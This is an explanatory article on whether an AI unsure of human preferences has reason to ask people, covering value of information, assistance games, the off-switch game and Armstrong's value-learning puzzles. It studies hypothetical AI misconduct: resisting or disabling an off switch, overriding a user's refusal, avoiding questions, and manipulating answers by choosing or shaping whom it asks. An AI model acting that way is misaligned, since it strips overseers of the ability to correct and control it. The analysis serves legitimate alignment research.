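# Is it safe for an AI to ask people what they want when it is unsure?

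## What it means for an AI to be unsure what people want

People who give instructions to an AI system usually leave something out. Suppose a user tells her AI assistant to free up space on her laptop, and the assistant finds a large folder of old project files. The assistant cannot tell from her request whether she wants the folder deleted. It can delete the folder, leave it alone, or ask her. Deleting it is what she wants if she has finished with the files, but otherwise she loses work she cannot replace. Leaving it harms nobody but frees no space, and asking takes a little of her time.

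The same choice also comes up when far more than a folder is at stake, which is why it interests researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. Some hope that an AI that is unsure what people want will check with them before doing anything drastic and let them stop it. Critics doubt that the uncertainty would last, and some of them doubt that the AI would ask in good faith. Both sides take most of their terms from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

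A *utility function* ranks outcomes by giving each one a number. An agent with a utility function picks the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's number multiplied by its probability. Machine-learning researchers use *reward function* for the same idea, a rule that scores states, actions or whole histories. The function that matters for the assistant is the user's, which the assistant does not know. Instead, it has a *hypothesis space*, the set of possible human preferences to which it gives a nonzero probability. Its probabilities over that set are its *prior* before it sees a piece of evidence and its *posterior* afterwards.

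Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses: the user has finished with the folder, or she still needs it. Its prior for "still needs it" is 20 percent, and it can check a log of when she last opened the folder. Among 100 users like her, 20 still need their folder, and 16 of those opened it this month. Of the 80 who have finished, 4 opened it this month. If the log shows a visit this month, the posterior for "still needs it" is 80 percent, because 16 of the 20 users who opened their folder need it. If the log shows no visit, the posterior is 5 percent, because only 4 of the remaining 80 users need it.

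### What an answer is worth

Suppose deleting a folder that the user has finished with has a utility of 10, deleting one that she needs has a utility of −90, and leaving it alone has a utility of 0. Before the assistant looks at the log, deleting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so its best option without asking is to leave the folder alone. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it deletes the folder in the 80 percent of cases where she has finished with it and otherwise leaves it alone, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. This expected gain of 8 from deciding after an answer instead of before it is the *value of information*.

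Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write this out for an AI agent that talks to a user. The agent has a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possible preference $\theta$, and $U(\theta, a)$ is the utility of action $a$ if $\theta$ is the true one. The value of acting now is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a).$$

A question $q$ may bring any of several answers $y$, and each answer would turn the belief $b$ into a posterior $b_y$. The value of the question is then

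$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b).$$

The agent asks the question when this number exceeds the burden the question puts on the user, and otherwise acts on its best guess. If it could ask several questions, it picks the one with the largest difference between the two.

How the value moves with the assistant's uncertainty is less obvious than the formula suggests. These are the figures for different starting probabilities:

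| Chance that she still needs the folder | Expected utility of deleting now | Best choice without asking | Expected utility after an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −85 | leave (0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | −40 | leave (0) | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | −10 | leave (0) | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 0 | either (0) | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 5 | delete (5) | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 9 | delete (9) | 9.9 | 0.9 |

If an interruption loses the user 1 point, the assistant should ask unless the chance that she has not finished is very low or very high. The answer is worth most when that chance is 10 percent, where deleting and leaving are equally good choices, rather than at 50 percent, where the assistant is least certain. Under a fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90 percent sure", the assistant would not ask at 5 percent, because it is 95 percent sure that she has finished, even though the answer is still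 worth more than 4 points. Dong and colleagues object to confidence thresholds for this reason and because someone has to retune them for every task. In their tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping, the value-of-information rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

If an assistant acts without asking, the user may still be able to correct it afterwards. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) account for such corrections in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Suppose the file example includes a recycle bin, so that a user who needs the folder notices and restores it, for a loss of 2 points. If there is a 20 percent chance that she needs it, deleting is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 points, while asking is worth 8 − 1 = 7. The assistant should delete the folder, provided that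 she would notice before the bin empties.

In both systems, a language model estimates the probabilities and simulates the user's possible replies. The 20 percent in the example would be the model's guess, and any error in it would affect every later step.

### Good's theorem

The values in the last column are all positive, which reflects a general result. In a three-page note of 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Frank Ramsey had also proved an analogous result before Good, in a note that lay in his papers until the philosopher Brian Skyrms came across it in 1986.

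To prove this, let $f(j,k)$ be what action $j$ contributes to expected utility when the answer is $k$. An agent that decides now must choose one action for all the answers, and gets $\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$. An agent that waits can choose a separate action for each answer, and gets $\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)$. The second quantity cannot be smaller, because the best action for each answer does at least as well for that answer as any other action. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare the waiting agent to a government that may give each US state the tax regime that suits it best, instead of imposing one on the whole country.

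Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is positive only if the information might change the decision, so it can be zero. The access log illustrates both cases. Starting from 20 percent, the assistant has an 80 percent chance of finding no recent visit, in which case deleting is worth 5 points. Otherwise it leaves the folder alone, so a free look is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. Starting from 50 percent, even an empty log would only bring the probability down to about 17 percent. Deleting would still be worse than leaving the folder alone, so the look is worth nothing.

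Despite that 4-point gain, the assistant does more damage with the log than without it. If it has no log and no way to ask, it never touches the folder, but with the log it deletes whenever she has not been there lately, and in 4 cases out of 100 it destroys files she needs. Good's theorem is about averages calculated with the agent's own probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee that a better-informed agent does less damage.

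The theorem also rests on conditions that a real question may not meet. The information must be free, which means that getting it takes no time and forgoes no opportunities, as well as costing no money. The agent must expect to update its beliefs correctly and then choose well. Looking must also leave the thing looked at unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. Some information spoils the outcome it concerns. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who could learn who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. An assistant that asks its user what she would like for her surprise party creates a similar problem. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) add cases from economics in which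 other people react to someone having gathered information, and everyone ends up worse off.

Ahmed and Salow raise a stranger objection. A clock hand can point in any of 60 unmarked directions, and someone who glances at it can tell its position only to within one place on either side. If it points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so a bet on "even" looks good but loses. The same thing happens at every position, so the free glance reliably produces a losing bet. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can work like this, but Ahmed and Salow's conclusion does not depend much on the clock. They conclude that it is valuable to make one's action depend on the answer to the question, and that looking is rational when it is a way to do so. A vague reply from a user may shift an assistant's probabilities without making its action depend on what the user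 wants.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) deals with agents that have a range of probabilities, rather than the single one Good's agent has, and that judge each option by its lowest expected value over the range. Free information can make such an agent worse off if it has to act on what it learns, but not if it can ignore it. An AI that practices *deference*, letting a person's decision settle what it does, gives up the option of ignoring what it learns.

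### Facts and preferences

The assistant can be unsure whether a backup of the folder exists, or how much the user would mind losing the files. The formula treats both the same way, since $\theta$ can stand for either. In practice, the assistant can look for a backup itself, and finding one settles the first question, but nothing on the laptop records how much the user would mind.

An assistant that is unsure what a person wants depends on her for evidence. Rohin Shah, summarising Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* for the Alignment Newsletter, quotes Russell's principle that the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour. Answering a question is behaviour too. To learn from behaviour, an AI needs a model of how what people say and do relates to what they want, which Shah thinks sounds extremely hard to get completely right.

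Often a single request involves both kinds of uncertainty. Shah's example is a person who sends a machine for coffee. The request suggests she believes there is reasonably priced coffee nearby. If the machine learns that there is none, it can no longer be sure what she wants. She would probably not want it to walk hundreds of miles, so it should go back and ask.

The person may not know what she wants either. London and Mohseni model someone who is unsure of her own values and can think further before she chooses. They assume that she does not expect reflection to make an option look better or worse on average. She still gains from it, because reflection can split a coarse option into finer ones. For example, a user might be indifferent about deleting "the project folder", then realise that she would happily lose the drafts but hate to lose the final versions. She can then delete only the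 drafts. London and Mohseni prove that under broad conditions such a pause has strictly positive expected utility. So a question from an AI may lead her to form a preference she did not already have, which can help her but also gives the AI some influence over that preference.

### Three questions and four positions

Discussions of whether AI systems should ask people what they want tend to confuse whether the AI has a reason to ask, whether asking makes people safer, and whether the AI's uncertainty is of the right kind.

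The value-of-information formula shows only how much reason the AI has to ask, judged by the AI's own probabilities. Whether asking makes the user safer depends on what the AI would have done otherwise. At 20 percent, the assistant has an excellent reason to ask, but the question does nothing to protect the folder, because an assistant that could not ask would have left it alone. The user stands to gain disk space, but if she clicks the wrong button, she loses files the assistant would otherwise have left alone. At 5 percent, the question does protect her, because the assistant was about to delete the folder.

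The assistant also needs the right kind of uncertainty. Suppose the folder also holds the only copy of her sister's thesis, which she has forgotten about. Both of the assistant's hypotheses concern whether she has finished with her own files. It asks whether she has, she truthfully says yes, and it deletes the folder, including the thesis. Alignment researchers call it *misspecification* when the AI's set of hypotheses, or its model of how people answer, leaves out the truth. More evidence of the same sort would not have helped, because a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero however often the AI updates.

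Researchers have taken four positions on these questions. Russell and his collaborators hold that an AI which is uncertain about human preferences has a reason of its own to consult people and to let them switch it off. They argue this using a small model called the off-switch game. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, argues that an AI whose goal depends on what people tell it may do better by avoiding the question or steering the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ryan Carey warn that such an AI can become confident in a wrong view of what people want, and will then no longer accept correction. The fourth position is that an AI should recognise when its experience does not settle whether an outcome is desirable, and ask a person in those cases. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, presents this as a research problem. The four positions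 do not belong to four separate camps, since Yudkowsky contributed to two of them.

They disagree first about small probabilities of drastic outcomes, meaning extreme outcomes that nobody can undo. In the file example, the assistant deletes the folder when the chance of a mistake is 1 percent, because asking is slightly more trouble than the answer is worth, and one user in a hundred loses her work. They disagree about whether that reasoning is acceptable when the loss is much larger than a folder. They also disagree about how much a human answer is worth, given that people make mistakes and that an AI can influence what they say. Finally, they disagree about whether the AI systems people use today can tell when they ought to ask, which is a question experiments can help answer.

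## The case that uncertainty gives an AI reason to ask

AI researchers usually count a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this definition is a mistake and sets out an alternative in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that somebody has to supply the objectives, and people are bad at saying what they want. One of his examples is the software that chooses what social media users see. Its designers told it to maximise clicks. In Russell's account, the software learned to make its users more predictable, because it is easier to find things that predictable users will click on. Russell also argues that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

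Russell wants to build machines whose actions are likely to achieve *our* objectives, and he proposes three principles for them, which Rohin Shah quotes in his newsletter. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Such a machine does badly at its objective whenever it guesses wrong about what people want, and it treats its guesses as possibly wrong. Asking people helps it do better, so it has a reason to ask even without a rule telling it to.

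### Assistance games

Russell and three Berkeley colleagues put these principles into mathematical form. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. The human knows a parameter $\theta$ that describes what she wants. The robot has only a prior over $\theta$. At each step $t$ both players see the state of the world $s_t$, both choose an action, and both receive the same reward, which depends on $\theta$. Together they try to maximise

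$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the human's and the robot's actions and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The robot's reward is the human's reward, but that does not mean it shares her tastes. If it learns that she likes coffee in the morning, it brings her coffee without wanting any itself. It may also ask her what the button with the steam symbol on the coffee machine does. Asking is one of the robot's possible actions, and whether it asks depends on the value of information.

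The human also has a reason to help the robot learn. Suppose she needs office supplies, and values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If only those first two items mattered, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot could not tell from two staples how slight her preference is, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1.

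Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated this kind of teaching in a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot made better choices after watching a simulated human who tried to show it where the rewards were than after watching one who just collected them.

Teaching can also backfire. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell studies a game in which a person uses her actions purely as a code for a robot to read. The pair can learn as well as is theoretically possible if the robot reads the code as she meant it, but can do arbitrarily badly if it does not. A user has the same problem if she answers her assistant's question literally when the assistant expects a hint.

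### The off-switch game

In many decision problems, an agent's uncertainty about its reward function doesn't affect its behavior. If the agent can never learn more about the reward, it can treat the average of the possible reward functions as the true one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an off switch changes this, because a person's decision to use it is evidence about what she wants.

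In the game, the robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which gives the human a utility of $U$. It can do nothing, which amounts to switching itself off and gives her 0. Or it can defer to her by proposing the action and waiting. She then either allows the action, which gives her $U$, or switches the robot off, which gives her 0. The robot knows only how probable different values of $U$ are. The human in the game knows $U$, although real people sometimes lack information that the AI has.

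The philosopher Sven Neth works through Russell's hotel-booking example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), with a user called Alice. Her assistant has found an expensive hotel but does not know whether she would want it. It thinks the booking's utility to her could be anything between −40 and 60, with every value equally likely.

- If the assistant books the room, the expected utility is 10, halfway between −40 and 60.
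- If it does nothing, the utility is 0.
- If it defers, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice wants the room and says yes. Her utility in those cases averages 30. In the other 40 percent she says no and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

If the assistant would otherwise have booked the room, asking Alice first gains 8 points on average. The gain comes entirely from the bookings she stops. There is a 0.4 probability that she would dislike the hotel, and booking it would then lose her 20 points on average, so the expected gain from asking is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points.

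The same calculation works for any set of beliefs. Let $G$ be the probability that the action is good for the human multiplied by the average gain in those cases, and let $L$ be the probability that it is bad multiplied by the average loss. Acting is worth $G - L$, doing nothing is worth 0, and deferring is worth $G$. Deferring beats acting by $L$ and doing nothing by $G$, so the robot's incentive to defer is the smaller of the two. In Alice's case $G$ is 18 and $L$ is 8, so the incentive is 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, the incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is an instance of Good's theorem in which the human's decision is the free information.

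The result depends on the human's decision being related to $U$. Suppose Alice tossed a coin to decide whether to allow the booking. Deferring would then be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the assistant would do better to book the room without asking. Likewise, a robot that sees being switched off as a random event unrelated to $U$ has no reason to leave the off switch alone. An earlier proposal by Nate Soares and colleagues adjusted the agent's utility function so that it would accept shutdown, but according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this could at best make the agent indifferent to being shut down. In the off-switch game, the robot prefers to leave the decision to the human.

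The AI's preference for asking can be very weak. Neth considers an assistant that thinks the hotel's utility to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, and so is 90 percent sure that she wants it. Booking has an expected utility of 40, and deferring to her has 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The theorem assumes that asking doesn't reduce utility, but if interrupting Alice reduces hers by 1 point, the assistant books the room without asking. The incentive to ask also disappears as the AI becomes certain, which is why Yudkowsky objects that an AI that has finished learning will stop deferring.

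### When the person may answer wrongly

Suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether or not she would like the hotel. She then turns down some bookings she would have enjoyed and approves some she will regret. Deferring is worth

$$(1-e) \times 18 - e \times 8 = 18 - 26e.$$

This is more than the 10 points from booking without asking as long as $e$ is below 8/26, or about 0.31. The assistant should therefore ask Alice even if she answers wrongly a quarter of the time. In general the threshold is $L/(G+L)$, which is much lower for an assistant that is already nearly sure.

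| Range the assistant considers possible | Booking without asking | Deferring, if Alice never errs | Deferring, with errors | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 18 − 26e | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 − 41e | about 1.2% |

In these figures, all mistakes are equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. In their model, a person lets the action go ahead with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more error-prone person. If $\beta$ is 10, Alice approves a hotel worth −2 points to her about 45 percent of the time, but one worth −20 points only about 12 percent of the time. Over the range from −40 to 60, she is wrong in roughly 14 percent of cases, and deferring is worth about 16.5. If she made as many mistakes but made them regardless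 of the stakes, deferring would be worth about 14.4. How much an error rate matters therefore depends a good deal on which questions people get wrong.

For a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to defer:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot\pi^H$ measures how much more willing the human becomes to allow the action as its utility rises, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions track what is good for her. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The second term is larger in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on her own. The car has little uncertainty about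 what it should do, and a toddler pressing a big red button is almost no evidence about whether the car is driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to give her the button.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. Further uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers the value of what it does, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. An AI with too little uncertainty is hard to correct, so the designer needs to get the amount about right rather than maximize it.

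The game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide whether to act. Shah makes the related criticism that the game ends after a single decision. In a longer game, a robot that was fairly sure that doing nothing is harmless could disable the switch, do nothing, and watch the human until it understood why she wanted it off. Shah does not think this would obviously be bad, since the robot stays idle until it knows how to help. However, people would lose the switch because the robot believed that doing nothing is harmless.

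### Asking during the task instead of before it

An AI can also learn what people want in one phase and act on that knowledge in another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse this arrangement in their paper on assistance games. In the second phase the robot receives no further evidence, so its best policy is to act as if the average of the remaining possibilities were true. For example, a robot that has narrowed $\theta$ to between 0 and 1/3 acts as if $\theta$ were 1/6. It may still be very uncertain, but its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to ask anyone.

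Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) note in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that developers often collect feedback before training begins, when people know least about what information would help the agent.

Shah, Freire and colleagues, including Russell, argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that an AI does better when it learns and acts within the same task. It can then ask only about what matters, when it matters, and keep its options open in the meantime.

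Alice's assistant may need to ask her far fewer questions if it can wait until it has looked at hotels. Suppose there are twenty things about hotels she might care about, such as the view, the breakfast and the distance from the station, and each question uses up half a point of her patience. If the assistant had to learn her tastes in advance, it would use up 10 points before looking at a single hotel. If it can ask later, it may find that the only hotel with a free room differs from her usual one just in price, so one question is enough.

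Or suppose that Alice is in a meeting and the last room is about to be taken. If the assistant can't hold the room, it must either book it now, which gains 10 points, or lose it. If it can make a cancellable reservation, with a deduction of 1 point, it can hold the room and ask her afterwards, which gains 18 − 1 = 17 points. An assistant that did not expect to learn anything more would have no use for the reservation.

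### A test in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games. The original paper showed that the pair's best joint strategy depends on the past only through the robot's current belief about $\theta$, which simplified the problem but still left a very large calculation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human already knows $\theta$ to reduce the calculation's complexity by an exponential factor. Their method also allowed for humans who are not fully rational. Even so, studies of assistance games before 2025 used fewer than 20 possible goals.

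Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human player sees the plan of a house and starts to build it from blocks. The assistant works on the same site but cannot see the plan. Both gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point whenever either does so incorrectly.

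A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, the assistant did not know what the house should look like, so placing or breaking a block usually lost points, and it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. But they warn that this could be dangerous, because it might give the assistant a reason to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

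Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate the consequences of its possible moves before choosing one. In the first round of tests, with a simulated human, the assistant built 27 percent of the house, compared with 7 percent for the best version of the standard algorithm.

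The simulated human needed to be realistic because the assistant learned what human actions mean by playing alongside it. To build it, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and combined imitation of their play with planning. Simulated players that only pursued the most reward predicted real people's actions poorly, and assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other simulated players.

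Finally, 16 people each built a house five times. After a practice build, they did the other four in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an experienced human player who also could not see the plan, and with a network that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to imitate a human helper. The table combines the participants' ratings with results from simulated players.

| Assistant | Block actions by simulated player | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness according to participants (out of 5) |
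|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation of a human helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Experienced human | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case the assistant built the walls too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others.

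This supports Russell's claim that a machine can be useful while uncertain about its goal and can treat a correction as information about that goal. It is much weaker evidence about asking, because the assistant never asks the human anything. It can only move, place blocks and break them. Mistakes are also easy to fix in this game, since either player can remove a wrong block, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. An assistant would have a harder task if people's goals were unlike anything in its training.

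Laidlaw and colleagues expect that the approach would lead a chatbot to ask questions. Developers usually train chatbots by having people rate individual replies, which discourages a model from asking for clarification because a question rarely looks like the best reply. They propose instead that one language model play a user with a hidden task, the assistant talk to it for as long as necessary, and another model judge at the end whether the assistant completed the task. Training would then reward a question that took one turn and prevented a failure.

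### Neth's objections

Russell hopes for *provably* beneficial AI systems, and Neth questions whether the off-switch game can provide that proof. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow the kind of decision rules the game describes, although he sees nothing in the design of current language models that obviously corresponds to them. He argues that such an agent might still fail to defer, either because it does not value learning or because it doubts that it would learn what the person really prefers.

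The first objection is that an AI might not maximise expected utility, or might not be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them may turn down free information because the evidence might mislead it. An agent that uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one may also turn down free information. When a referee suggested that developers should not build such agents, Neth replied that many people are cautious in these ways and may want their AI to be cautious on their behalf.

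Even an agent that maximises expected utility has to calculate its posterior probabilities. Doing this exactly is intractable in general, so real systems will approximate, and a sophisticated one will know that it sometimes gets the answer wrong. Neth shows that if an agent has any chance of updating incorrectly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information. This is enough to defeat a proof that covers every case, but it does not show how common such situations are, or whether a decision about an off switch is likely to be one.

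Neth's second objection seems more serious in practice. It still assumes an ideal agent, but drops the assumption that Alice's reply reveals her preferences perfectly. The assistant may mishear her, or she may be lying, deceiving herself, or answering strategically. The 1.2 percent threshold for the confident assistant comes from allowing for such errors. At any error rate above zero, a confident enough assistant will book without asking.

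Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that errors can outweigh the incentive to defer, but Neth adds that an agent may value information and still refuse to defer. Suppose the assistant considers values from −40 to 60, and Alice answers wrongly 40 percent of the time. If she says no, there is a 50 percent chance that she would like the hotel, so booking is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5. The assistant would therefore book the room even after she refused. It is willing to hear her answer but not to be bound by it, because always obeying her would lower its expected utility from 10 to 7.6.

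Neth accepts that an assistant with a reasonable prior should overrule Alice when it has good reason to think she is mistaken. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers the task of writing down exactly what people want. He worries that if people's answers can mislead the assistant, designers have to get the prior right instead, which he presumes is just as hard.

The hotel example still gives a reason to ask, because an assistant as unsure as the one in Russell's version should consult anyone who answers correctly at least 70 percent of the time. Neth's argument applies mainly to an assistant that is already confident, and then it matters a great deal whether the confidence is justified. He borrows a case from Russell in which an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky permanently orange. If the AI is confident enough that people would accept an orange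 sky, and suspects that their answers are sometimes unreliable, it carries out the plan without asking.

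## The case that an AI may avoid the question or steer the answer

In the off-switch game, Alice has a preference whether or not the assistant asks, and her answer is evidence about it. Stuart Armstrong studies systems in which the answer sets the AI's goal. Their designers can't write down what people want, so they write a rule for learning it, such as "whatever the programmer says is right". An AI that can predict or influence the answer then has some control over its own goal, and it may do better by not asking, or by asking someone who will give a convenient answer.

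### Cake or death

Armstrong's blog post *Cake, or death!* describes an agent that thinks two utility functions are equally likely to be right. One awards a point for every cake the agent gives someone, and the other awards a point for every death it causes. The agent can either give someone one cake or cause three deaths. Before it acts, it can ask its programmer which function is right without losing any points, and it will then do what the programmer says.

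If the AI doesn't ask, it stays undecided and values each cake and each death at half a point. One cake is then worth 0.5 points and three deaths are worth 1.5 points, so it causes three deaths.

The value of asking depends on how the designer sets up the calculation. Suppose the agent expects the answer to change its values but rates its future actions by its present ones. If the programmer says "cake", it will make one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 from not asking, so the agent does not ask. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem.

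To fix this, the designer has to tie the correctness of a utility function to the world the agent ends up in. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the formula. The agent should choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_w P(w \mid e, a) \sum_u u(w)\, P(C(u) \mid w),$$

where $e$ is the evidence so far, $w$ is a possible world, and $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function. In the world where the programmer says "cake", cake is certainly correct, so one cake counts as 1. In the world where the programmer says "death", three deaths count as 3. Asking is now worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and the agent asks. In the naive version, $P(C(u) \mid e, a)$ stands in place of $P(C(u) \mid w)$. Armstrong warns that designers can easily make this substitution without noticing.

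The corrected agent still goes wrong if it can foresee the answer. Suppose it has worked out from earlier conversations that the programmer would say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it remains undecided, and three deaths are still worth 1.5. So it doesn't ask, and it causes three deaths even though it knows the programmer would have said "cake".

The fault here is in the learning rule, which changes the agent's values when it hears an answer but not when it can predict one. A child follows the same rule if he takes a cookie without asking because he knows his mother would say no. The rule can also make an agent ask too readily. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, and foresaw the answer "cake", asking would be worth 3 points and not asking 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 points to hear the answer it already expected.

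### No predictable shifts

Someone who learns from evidence correctly cannot expect it to push her beliefs in a particular direction. When the file assistant checks the access log, its estimate rises from 20 percent to 80 percent in 20 cases out of 100 and falls to 5 percent in the other 80. The average estimate after checking is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, the same as before.

Armstrong's remedy is to require the same of values. For every action $a$ and every utility function $u$,

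$$\mathbb{E}[P(C(u)) \mid a] = P(C(u)).$$

He called this "conservation of expected correctness" and later "conservation of expected ethics". An answer can still move the agent from 50 percent to certainty, provided it thought both answers equally likely beforehand. But if it is sure that the programmer would say "cake", it must already be sure that cake is right, so it assigns no value to three deaths whether or not it asks.

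In a 2014 sequel, Armstrong found a case that this condition misses. In the 2015 version, the agent can make three of the easy option or one of the hard one. It does not yet know whether cake or death is the easy option, but it will find out before it acts. If cake and death are equally likely to be right, it plans to make three of whichever is easy, for an expected value of 1.5. Now suppose that a reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the hard one. If it listens, it will end up making one of the right thing, worth 1, so it has a reason not to listen. The agent still satisfies the condition, because its odds on cake and death stay at 50–50 whether it listens or not.

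Armstrong called this the "ultra-sophisticated" version. To deal with it, he extended the condition to hold given any fact $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}[P(C(u) \mid h, a)] = P(C(u) \mid h).$$

An agent that listened to the source would conclude that, given that death is easy, death is certainly wrong. Under the stronger condition, it must reach the same conclusion even if it doesn't listen, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen.

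An agent that met this condition would ask questions only because the answers improve its decisions. However, Armstrong did not know how to build one, and he was unsure whether the condition was too strong to be useful. He proposed a cruder substitute, an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. Suppose that it now maximises $u$ and will switch to $v$ when it receives a signal. At the switch, its utility becomes

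$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid \text{switch}) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{no switch}).$$

The adjustment subtracts what the agent expects to gain from $v$ and adds what it would have expected to gain from $u$, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch.

Making an AI indifferent to changes in its values removes its incentive to manipulate people, but also any incentive to ask them what they want. Armstrong notes that a designer could add a preference for learning, which would make the AI depart from indifference by a measurable amount. An indifferent AI may also neglect the equipment people use to update its values, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

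### Choosing whom to ask

In another of Armstrong's examples, the agent can choose whom to ask instead of having only one programmer. There are 100 people called Happy Harry, who will answer "cake", and one called Gory Gertrude, who will answer "death". The agent can produce either one cake or three deaths. Asking a Harry is worth 1 to the agent, asking nobody is worth 1.5, and asking Gertrude is worth 3, so it seeks out Gertrude. It asks a real person a plain question and acts on her honest answer, but it has chosen the outcome by choosing whom to ask.

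A designer might require the agent to ask a random person. The chance of picking Gertrude would be 1 in 101, and asking would be worth about 1.02. But Armstrong also has the agent raise the next generation of 1,000 people before it asks, and decide how many of them will be Harrys. If it makes them all Gertrudes, a random person will say "death" about 91 percent of the time, and asking will be worth about 2.8.

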